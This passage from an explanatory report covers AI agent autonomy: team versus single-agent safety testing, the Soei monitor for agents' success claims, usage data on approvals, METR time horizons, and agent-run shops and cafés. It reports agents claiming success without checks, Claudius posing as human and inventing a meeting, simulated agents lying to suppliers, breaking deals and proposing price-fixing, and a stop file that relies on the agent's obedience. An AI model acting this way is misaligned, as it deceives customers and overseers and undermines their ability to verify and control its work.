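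No program could meet both the 95% target and the cost limit. Of the 100 patients in the test group, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 were discharged at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up, and used the single agent's choice as the standard.

In each team, a project manager split the program into eight parts and gave each part to a different coder, and the coders could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and no more than about 5 with the other two models. On a second job, building a news recommender that had to balance misinformation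 against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results on one job are therefore a poor guide to how a team of its agents will do on another.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams tended to test less often than single agents, and sometimes explained a problem away or left it to somebody else. Across the five models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents' programs than for teams' programs. Adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

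This fits diffusion of responsibility, the idea from social psychology that people are less likely to act when others could. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model that read the transcripts had information about how each run ended, although it had to quote evidence for every behaviour it recorded. The link was also weaker for the news recommender.

The researchers then tried several remedies:

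- **Review.** Coders, separate reviewers or the manager had to approve each part. This did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.
- **Responsibility for everyone.** Each coder was responsible for the whole system and free to fix any part of it. This did not close the gap in the sepsis job.
- **A safety lead.** One coder was responsible for the finished program and could change any file. This was the most reliable single remedy, but its effect was uneven on two of the five models.
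- **A safety lead and a written specification.** The manager also wrote down what a safe program had to do before dividing the work. This combination worked best, although with Claude Opus 4.6 it only partly closed the gap on the news recommender.

The specification alone did little to make agents test more. It seems to have helped by making them more cautious with their own parts of the work, which would explain why it worked well alongside a lead.

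The jobs involved a deliberate conflict between goals, which a broken checkout page does not, and all the agents were Claude models. But the failure to run the finished program could happen wherever agents pass work from one to the next, as they do at LaunchDarkly. An online shop that uses agents this way could make one of them responsible for placing a test order after every deployment and allow it to reverse the change if the order fails.

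### Verified, unverified and contested claims in Soei

Soei, the monitoring system from Khan and Kumar K S that also proposes evidence gates for autonomy levels, treats an agent's report of success as a claim. It reads the agent's activity log, finds the last edit to the files in question and looks for a check after that edit. It then gives the claim one of three labels:

- **Verified:** a check ran on the changed work after the last edit and did not fail.
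- **Unverified:** no check ran after the last edit.
- **Contested:** a check ran after the last edit and failed, but the agent still reported success.

The shop's agent might change the payment address, place a successful test order, then edit the address again and report that it has finished. That claim is unverified because the test order, though genuine, was placed before the last edit.

Many kinds of check count as verification, including compiling the code, running the changed program and opening the page in a browser. Including informal checks matters because agents seldom run formal tests. In the 45 working sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied, formal tests made up only 4.5% of the agent's checks, while running the changed program accounted for 40% and browser checks for 21%. Their first rules for identifying checks missed many informal ones and labelled 42% of the stretches of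 work that changed code as unverified, compared with 25% under the final rules.

Khan then audited the labels without knowing in advance what the sample would show. Of 30 stretches labelled unverified, 25 really had no check, and of 30 labelled verified, 29 really had one. Correcting for these errors gives

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 0.234

so about 23% of the stretches ended without a check, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 36%. The sessions all came from one developer using one coding agent. Khan and Kumar K S also cite a study called AgentLens, in which 10.7% of another agent's successful attempts at a coding benchmark had missing checks or similar problems, such as blind retries.

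The audit shows that Soei usually detects whether a check took place, but not that verified work is more likely to be correct. Because the prototype doesn't record whether a check passed, it never uses the "contested" label and counts a failed test order as verification. Reading the outcome of each check would fix these problems but not the discount error, because the agent's mistaken test ran after the last edit and passed. Soei requires evidence beyond the agent's statement before it labels work as verified, but the agent can still choose and write the check.

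Soei also distinguishes the changes an agent requested from the changes that took effect. Of 3,548 requests to edit a file, 40 never succeeded. A log that recorded only the requests would have listed those 40 edits as complete.

It is not yet known whether the labels help anyone make better decisions. Khan and Kumar K S plan to show at least 16 developers recorded sessions with planted false reports of success, and measure how often they accept the false reports. The study should include some false reports that Soei labels as verified, because developers who trust the label may check those reports less carefully than they would without it.

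## Usage data on how much freedom people give agents

Usage records show how much freedom people choose to give agents within the limits set by a platform. The largest public records cover coding agents, which do most of their work before software goes live, so they contain little about agents that maintain a service in production. But they are the best evidence so far of how people's trust changes with experience.

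### The length of a turn in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records. One comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, whose sessions Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (actions such as running a command or sending a message) made by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't link those calls into sessions, so it judges each one on its own. Privacy rules keep its staff from reading the records, and Claude does most of the classifying.

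The main measure for Claude Code is the length of a turn, which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which reflects the longest turns, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

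The growth at the 99.9th percentile reflects a few ambitious uses, the longest one in a thousand turns. Turn length stayed about the same at nearly every percentile below the 99th. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the number of users, which doubled by mid-February, brought in newcomers who changed the mix of uses, and that people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

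### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise agents. New users who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. This shift moves them from approver towards observer on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale. Another possible explanation is that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

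The difference may be partly due to who keeps using the product. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to automate from the start. Following the same users over time would show how much each changed.

Interrupting is also a weaker safeguard than approving when an action takes effect at once, and it only works if somebody is watching. A user can stop a long rewrite halfway, but can't recall an email to a customer. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a week would still take about eight irreversible actions a week.

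Claude Code also limits its own freedom by stopping to ask users questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). In 7% of interruptions, they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying.

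The study's most direct evidence about running services comes from the tool calls. Claude scored groups of similar calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automated system health checks scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while deploying bug fixes to live web applications scored 4.8 and 3.6. These scores are rough judgements, and some of the calls may come from simulations. Still, they suggest that people let agents monitor a service alone more readily than change it, which fits with Microsoft's customers starting with a read-only agent.

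Across the whole sample, 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. That is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. But a customer may review an agent's work later, in a system Anthropic can't see.

### Anthropic's case for a "deployment overhang"

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". It bases this partly on the smooth growth in the length of the longest turns. If better models were the only cause, turn length should have jumped with each release. The smooth growth suggests that users' trust, their choice of tasks and improvements to the product also mattered, and that existing models could already have worked for longer than they did.

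Turn length doesn't measure freedom very well. A turn can be long because the job is hard, the model is slow, or the agent is waiting for tests to finish. A faster model that does the same job in half the time will have shorter turns even if its user gives it just as much freedom. Anthropic accepts that the measure is imperfect. The smooth growth in turn length is decent evidence that model releases were not the only influence, but it doesn't show that users could safely have given agents more freedom.

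Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is encouraging, but models also improved during those months. Freedom and capability therefore rose together, and the figures don't measure the gap between how much freedom people gave Claude Code and how much it was capable of using. Claude also judged which sessions had succeeded.

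The study then compares its longest turns, about 42 minutes, with an outside estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable. The first is the agent's running time and the second is a person's working time, and this difference is enough to remove most of the apparent gap. If an agent can do five hours of human work in 40 minutes, both figures could describe the same job.

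The conclusion may still be right, because somebody who approves hundreds of harmless commands by hand is probably supervising more closely than they need to. In Samaddar's demonstration, for example, a read-only command waited half an hour for approval. A convincing test would be to turn on automatic approval for randomly chosen sessions and count the mistakes that reach production. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so it benefits if customers let the agent do more.

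The company also concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action. Its data show that experienced users prefer to supervise by interrupting the agent, but not whether this catches as many serious mistakes as approving each action.

### Who makes the decisions in a session

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measures freedom by whether the person or the agent makes each decision. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and divided them into planning (what to do and what counts as done) and execution (which files to change and what code to write). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

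An online shop's owner makes a planning decision by asking for gift cards that customers can spend over several orders, while choosing where to store the remaining balance is an execution decision. Execution decisions can have commercial consequences too, for instance if the agent's design lets customers spend the same balance twice by placing two orders at once.

A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions. Prompts led to about eight actions when the user kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude controlled the planning. The number of actions also varied with the user's expertise in the task, which a model rated from the transcript. Novices' prompts typically led to five actions and experts' prompts to 12.

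Most of that difference seems to come from the circumstances of the work. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale came with only 9% more actions. The four steps from novice to expert would compound to about 41% more, compared with 140% before adjustment.

Expertise was also associated with success. Novices' sessions reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. Verified success required a favourable judgement from a model and at least one piece of hard evidence, such as a commit matching the work, a passing test or the user's confirmation. The ratings of expertise and success are not fully independent. A model rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify and by who corrected whom, so a session that went well may have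 made its user look more expert.

Code from a verified success can also fail later. An agent that misunderstands how a discount should work can write a passing test and commit the code, and Anthropic can't see what happens to the code after the session.

Sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% of the total over the seven months. The study covers only interactive sessions and leaves out runs without a person in the conversation, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. The data therefore exclude many of the agents with the most freedom. For example, an agent that starts when an alert fires, as Replit's Monitoring Agent does, would be left out.

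### Long turns in Jellyfish's telemetry

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* provides a partly independent check. Jellyfish, which analyses data from companies' engineering teams, combined their Claude Code telemetry with GitHub records. The median turn lasted one minute, the 99th percentile was 27 minutes and the 99.9th was 94 minutes.

Jellyfish's median turn length agrees with Anthropic's. Jellyfish measures turns in whole minutes and adds one to the difference between start and end, so it can't record a turn as shorter than one minute. Its longest turns are about twice as long as Anthropic's. Jellyfish's data are from later in 2026 and its customers are companies, but its totals also include idle gaps.

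Turn length doesn't show whether an agent was programming, waiting or monitoring a service, or whether the monitoring was useful. In a small sample of the longest turns, Jellyfish found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another woke up every ten minutes, checked something and produced no output. Jellyfish regards this second agent as more of a "bot" and left such cases out of a closer analysis, but an engineer responsible for a live service might call it monitoring.

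Jellyfish's data do not clearly support its claim that Claude Opus 4.7 extended the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile of turn length was around 70–100 minutes for Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.7 it rose above 150 minutes while people were first trying the model, then settled near 90, within the older model's range. The increase looks more like a burst of experiments than a lasting change.

Jellyfish also classed 83% of the longest turns as having low supervision, meaning that a person was active for no more than 30% of the time. Among turns below the 90th percentile in length, the share was 9%. Much of this difference comes from turn length itself, because two minutes of typing make up two-thirds of a three-minute turn but only 2% of a 94-minute one, even if the user is equally careful in both.

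The longest turns produced about 11 times as many merged pull requests as the short ones. But they lasted at least 94 minutes, while turns below the 90th percentile averaged about four minutes at most, so the long turns produced fewer than half as many merged pull requests per minute. Their benefit, if any, is that each merged pull request takes less of a person's attention. Jellyfish found that long turns with low supervision added about 11 times as much code as closely supervised ones, but agents tend to write verbose code, so the extra code is a doubtful advantage.

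### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about 50 minutes. Jellyfish misread this measure as the time an agent can run when it used METR's trend to predict that agents would be able to run for four hours on a single task by the end of 2026.

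METR gives models a large set of software tasks and fits a curve to the results. In its basic form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If β were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks and 92% of one-hour tasks. An owner who wants to leave an agent alone cares more about those higher rates, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports an 80% horizon.

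*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had expanded the set to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more.

Much stronger models have come out since then. Cotra estimated that time horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. If the March estimate grew at those rates, the best models of December 2026 would have a time horizon of very roughly 30 to 70 hours.

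The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human task times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A reanalysis by Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

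METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in a 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that models kept improving quickly on tasks where software can check the answer and did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

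Work inside companies may be harder still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison challenges the extrapolations rather than METR's measurements, but a 12-hour horizon still doesn't guarantee a shop owner 12 hours' worth of dependable repairs.

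The time horizon measures capability because it depends on whether the model finishes the task without help, in a test where no real customers can be harmed. It stays the same whether the model's owner approves every command or lets it run unsupervised.

### Deployments started by agents

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, announced in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of the deployments on its platform, up from under 3% six months earlier. Vercel's undated post *Agentic Infrastructure* gives an intermediate figure of over 30% and attributes three-quarters of those deployments to Claude Code.

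paddo (2026) points out in *The Rollback Is the Product* that the total includes previews, which are temporary copies of a site that let people look at a change before customers see it. Suppose an agent creates nine previews of a new checkout page and the shop's owner publishes the last one. The agent has triggered 90% of the deployments, but the owner made the only decision that affected customers. Agents' share of deployments also rises when they need more attempts.

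Vercel's announcement is therefore good evidence that agents now do much of the routine work around deployment, but weak evidence about whether they have permission to change a live service. Vercel's operations agent, announced the same day, is read-only by default and recommends fixes for a person to approve. More recently, Vercel (2026) reported that agent-triggered deployments had grown 28-fold in 12 months. This figure measures the number of agent-triggered deployments rather than their share of all deployments, so it also rises as Vercel gains customers.

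At a Vercel event, Arthur Viegers of Cursor said that Shopify and Amplitude automatically review and merge 60–70% of their low-risk pull requests, while even a two-line change to authentication goes to a person. How much freedom this gives agents depends on how many pull requests the companies class as low-risk.

### Merges that nobody reviewed

People can also give agents more freedom by not reading AI-written code. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) analyses two years of telemetry from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros compared the two quarters when each team used AI tools least with the two when it used them most. Pull requests merged without review by either a person or an agent rose by 31.3%.

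The 31.3% that Faros reports is an increase in unreviewed merges, not the share of changes that went unreviewed. Faros gives no starting level, but if the share began at 10%, a 31.3% increase would take it to about 13%. It is also unclear from Faros's wording whether the share or the number of unreviewed merges rose. Merges per developer grew by 16.2%, so if the number rose by 31.3% and teams stayed the same size, the share grew by only about 13%, for example from 10% to 11.3%.

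Faros found that agents opened less than 1% of pull requests without a person initiating the work. This figure isn't directly comparable with Vercel's "more than half", which covers every deployment that an agent triggered, including at a user's request. The Faros figure may also leave out some agents' work, since systems like LaunchDarkly's submit pull requests under an engineer's name.

The most likely reason for the extra unreviewed merges is that reviewers couldn't keep up. The median time a pull request spent in review rose by 441.5%, and the average pull request was 51.3% larger. If this explanation is right, the teams gave AI-written code more freedom because they ran out of time, not because they trusted it more, and a record of approval settings would not show this.

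Faros connects heavier use of AI with worse results, including a 57.9% increase in monthly incidents and a 242.7% increase in incidents per merged pull request. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 57.9% more incidents and 16.2% more merges would raise the ratio by only about 36%. They may come from different teams or different ways of averaging, but the size of the larger one calls for caution. As paddo notes, Faros doesn't trace individual unreviewed changes to later failures. Its analysis had no comparison group and reported only statistically significant correlations, and the company sells tools for managing these problems.

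Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked more directly at agents' own pull requests in public code. It examined 230 that developers or agents merged in May and early June 2026, in projects that belonged to organisations or had some following. No person other than the author had reviewed 44.3% of them, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The rate ranged from 12.5% for Cursor to 66.7% for Claude Code. Some of that difference may come from the counting method, which excludes the author as a reviewer. If Claude Code submits a change under its user's name, the change counts as unreviewed even if the user read every line.

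### What raises each measure and what it leaves out

A more useful record for an online shop would start with the fault and show whether the agent or a customer noticed it first, which actions needed approval, whether customers could pay again afterwards, and whether the fault returned. None of the public datasets tracks an incident that far.

| Measure | What raises it | Monitoring | Verifying | Learning |
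|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn length (Anthropic, Jellyfish) | Harder jobs, more trust, slower models, waiting | Can't tell watching a service from idling | Time spent testing looks like any other time | An agent that learns a shortcut has shorter turns |
| Automatic approval (Anthropic) | Experience, keener users, easier settings | Covers only sessions that a user opened | Omits checks the user makes afterwards | Tracks the user's trust, not the agent's knowledge |
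| Agent's share of decisions and actions per prompt (Anthropic) | Expert users, broader requests | Leaves out runs without a user in the conversation | Stops before the code meets customers | Treats each session separately |
| Time horizon (METR) | More capable models, changes in the test tasks | The testers supply the problem | The testers check the result | Doesn't test whether one task helps with the next |
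| Share of deployments that agents trigger (Vercel) | More previews, repeated attempts, more coding by agents | Ends when the new version is up | Counts rejected previews as well as releases | Repeating a mistake adds to the count |
| Merges without review (Faros) | Overloaded reviewers, more code, deliberate automation | Ends when the change is merged | Omits tests and gradual release | Doesn't show whether anyone recorded the errors that got through |

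## Public experiments in which agents run a business or website

In most of the tests so far, a person had already decided what the agent should work on. A few public trials leave that decision to the agent, which picks the products, sets the prices and looks for customers. Its owner judges it by the money it makes rather than by uptime or passing tests. The best-documented trials sell snacks, gifts and coffee. Their agents need people to stack shelves, but the rest of the work is similar to running a website. It involves reading messages and sales figures, acting through software, and remembering what happened last week.

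### Project Vend's first shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with baskets and an iPad for paying. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool couldn't send real emails.

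Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and it refused requests for harmful items, but the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. An employee's joke about tungsten cubes started a craze for them, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. The shop's net worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes to sell below cost.

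Claudius also repeated a mistake it had recognised. An employee questioned the 25% staff discount because 99% of customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

On March 31 and April 1, Claudius claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer. Its notes afterwards recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never happened. Claudius depended on notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so an invented entry could mislead it later.

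### Checklists and an AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which weeks at a loss largely disappeared and the business expanded to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. It is hard to say how much the newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, contributed, because other things changed too. Anthropic gave Claudius customer records, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory that showed what each item had cost, and customers grew tired of haggling.

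One of the most effective changes Anthropic made was instructing Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic.

Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, but this helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Cash also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which give up all the revenue from a sale instead of part of it. In one message, it miscalculated the gap to its own sales target by $63.55. Cash and Claudius used the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses, so Cash was a poor check on Claudius's decisions.

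A third agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise and did better, perhaps because its job was clearly separate. It made a profit on some tungsten cubes after Andon Labs bought a laser engraver. Anthropic doesn't say whether it deducted the cost of the engraver, staff time or running the models from the profits it reports.

Customers could still fool the agents. An employee told Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius believed this, then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one and announced that a member of staff had won the job. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee mentioned that US law has banned such contracts since 1958.

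These customers were mostly colleagues having fun. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system, they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An online shop serves strangers, so the reporters' test is probably a better guide to how such an agent would do there.

### Simulated profits in Vending-Bench

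Vending-Bench, made by Andon Labs, simulates the same kind of business. In its second version, each model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI notes that this version added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into just over $8,000, while Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500.

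In another version of the vending simulation, several agents compete on the same street and can email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance in the summer of 2026, at $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and then undercut it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

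*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) says that Opus 5 won "only by repeatedly lying and breaking deals", but that claim is too strong because there was no honest version of Opus 5 for comparison. Still, the scoring does nothing to discourage dishonesty. In the real world, competitors who agree on a minimum price are usually breaking the law, and the machine's owner would be held responsible.

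Anthropic suspects that Claudius lost money because its training to be helpful made it treat customers as friends. Opus 5 had the opposite fault. The models are more than a year apart, but they also worked in different settings. Claudius chatted with real people who wanted a favour, while Opus 5 emailed anonymous rivals. An owner therefore can't assume that an agent will be as tough or as honest with customers as it was in a simulation.

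Researchers can run the simulated year five times, which they couldn't do with a real shop. However, the simulation also supplies the customers, whereas Andon Labs' real businesses have struggled to find enough of them.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease, gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

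By September, the shop had $60,000 left and had lost about $8,000 a month. At that rate the money will run out in spring 2027, about two years before the lease ends. The true loss may be larger if Andon Labs pays the rent or wages separately. A reporter from the news site SFGate, whom Slashdot quotes, found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

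Accounts differ on how much of the shop Luna runs. Fortune (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes the company's businesses as having zero human "decision-makers". A post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, says that Luna makes most of its dozens of daily decisions without human input and consults "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is uncertain. The SFGate reporter wrote that people still have to rubber-stamp every decision. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. The clerk ignores some of Luna's requests to check the back room to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended.

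The shop's first dismissal was a mixture of both. Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna only gave warnings and arranged extra training. Nothing prompted it to look at the policy until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for it and reconsider whether the worker was suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

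The company's café in Stockholm, which opened in mid-April, has an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona files for permits and does almost everything else except make and serve the coffee. Willison (2026) notes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that it ordered 120 eggs in the first week, although the café has no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also tried to solve the spoilage of fresh tomatoes by ordering 22.5 kg of canned ones for sandwiches.

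Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported in May that the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink, or over $100 a day, but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. By November, the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

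It is easier to show that the agents made poor decisions than to show how much they contributed to these losses. Andon Labs chose to open a café in a competitive market, and a human manager with the same premises and budget might also have failed. But some problems come from the experiment itself. At Andon Market, the SFGate reporter had to order a can of soda from Luna by telephone while the clerk stood at the counter.

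### Agents that tried to earn money online

A website has lower costs, but an agent still has to find customers for it. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes an agent called Tally. In September 2026, its owner gave it a $100 prepaid card and 60 days to earn $10,000. Tally runs a few times a day and keeps information between sessions only in text files. It chose to sell a $39 guide to running an agent like itself.

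By the end of day 2, the site had attracted 24 visitors and made no sales. Tally had also found a similar AI-run business that still showed no revenue after about 200 days. Tally decided not to change course yet, but wrote down some alternatives to consider on day 14.

Two days without a sale is weak evidence against the plan, because even if 3% of visitors bought the guide, 24 visitors would produce no sales 48% of the time. Traffic is the bigger problem, since reaching $10,000 would take 257 sales, which at 3% means almost 8,600 visitors, or more than 140 a day. The 60 days ended in late November, but there seems to be no independent report of the result.

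Tally writes the log, which helps sell the guide. A report of no revenue is believable because it is bad advertising, but a later claim of success would need support from the payment company's records. Tally also can't report every failure because, as it points out, a session that never starts can't log that failure.

According to the log, a file named STOP is meant to halt the agent, but it works only if Tally obeys it. The real limits are the prepaid card and the narrow access the owner granted.

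In another web trial, a developer set up a Claude agent to wake every two hours on a small rented server and try to earn money. *My AI Agent Finally Made Money* (agenthustler, 2026) reports that the agent earned nothing in its first 23 days, when it built products and the forum Hacker News hid its posts. After 41 days and more than 200 runs, it had made $6.74, or about three cents a run. A run every two hours would have meant nearly 500 runs in that time, so the agent probably ran much less often than scheduled.

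*My AI agent has been trying to make money for 15 days*, by WP Multitool, seems to be an earlier report of the same trial. Under the rules it describes, the agent had to stay within the law, spend none of its owner's money and use none of the owner's accounts. These rules protected the owner, but they also ruled out advertising and left the agent without an established audience.

Agents may do better with one part of an existing business. The owner of an AI consulting firm let Claude Code manage a real advertising campaign for 31 days and typed only one command each morning. According to Technically, this took about two minutes a day, while a human media buyer would spend one or two hours. The time saving is plausible, but the campaign "didn't go fully as planned", and the saving is worthwhile only if the advertisements still bring in customers.

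### Polsia's revenue and its customers' revenue

Polsia's AI agents build and run an online business for a customer for $50 a month plus 20% of revenue, according to Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K*. The founder, Ben Broca (also known as Ben Cera), has no employees. Polsia claims that its AI "co-founder" runs an entire company autonomously, according to Garfinkle (2026) in *The one-person unicorn*.

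Polsia's own income seems to have grown fast. Its founder first told Mixergy that its annual run rate (recent income scaled up to a year) was almost $800,000. By a second interview, Mixergy's *Polsia*, the claimed run rate was $10 million. But most of this income could come from people paying to try the product, so it is poor evidence that their businesses work.

A rough calculation suggests that the average Polsia customer sells very little. Between those interviews, Polsia claimed 6,000 companies and more than $6.3 million in annualised revenue, according to *How a Solo Founder Cloned Himself With AI*, in which henrythe9th interviewed an AI standing in for the founder. If every company paid $50 a month, subscriptions would bring in $3.6 million a year. If the other $2.7 million all came from Polsia's 20% share of customers' sales, the average company would sell $2,250 a year and keep $1,200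 after paying Polsia, before advertising and other costs. The real average could be higher or lower, since some companies may not pay the full subscription and others may buy extras.

No independent revenue figures for these companies seem to be public. When The Next New Thing suggested to Polsia's founder that few of them seemed to be making big money, he replied that fewer than 10% of Shopify stores are profitable and that Polsia had launched only a few months earlier. That is a reasonable defence of a young platform, but it also implies that far fewer than the 6,000 companies launched earn a living for their owners.

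### The jobs that people kept

The table lists what people still did in each trial and which part of the operating loop most clearly failed.

| Trial | What people kept | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Restocking, acting as wholesaler | Deciding (prices below cost) and remembering (discounts) |
| Project Vend, phase two | Approving purchases, deliveries, rescuing bad deals | Checking (customers' claims, the law) |
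| Andon Market | Lease, legal employment of staff, shop work, reviewing the dismissal | Remembering (the attendance policy) and deciding (what to sell) |
| Andon Café | Making and serving coffee, catching impossible orders | Checking (whether the kitchen could use an order) |
| Running Unattended | Opening accounts, funding the card, owning the business | Too early to tell on day 2 |
| agenthustler's trial | Providing the server and setting the rules | Deciding (what to sell and how to reach buyers) |

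Noticing problems was rarely the agents' main difficulty, since sales figures are easy to read and customers complained directly. An exception was Andon Market, where Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asking the clerk to remove it.

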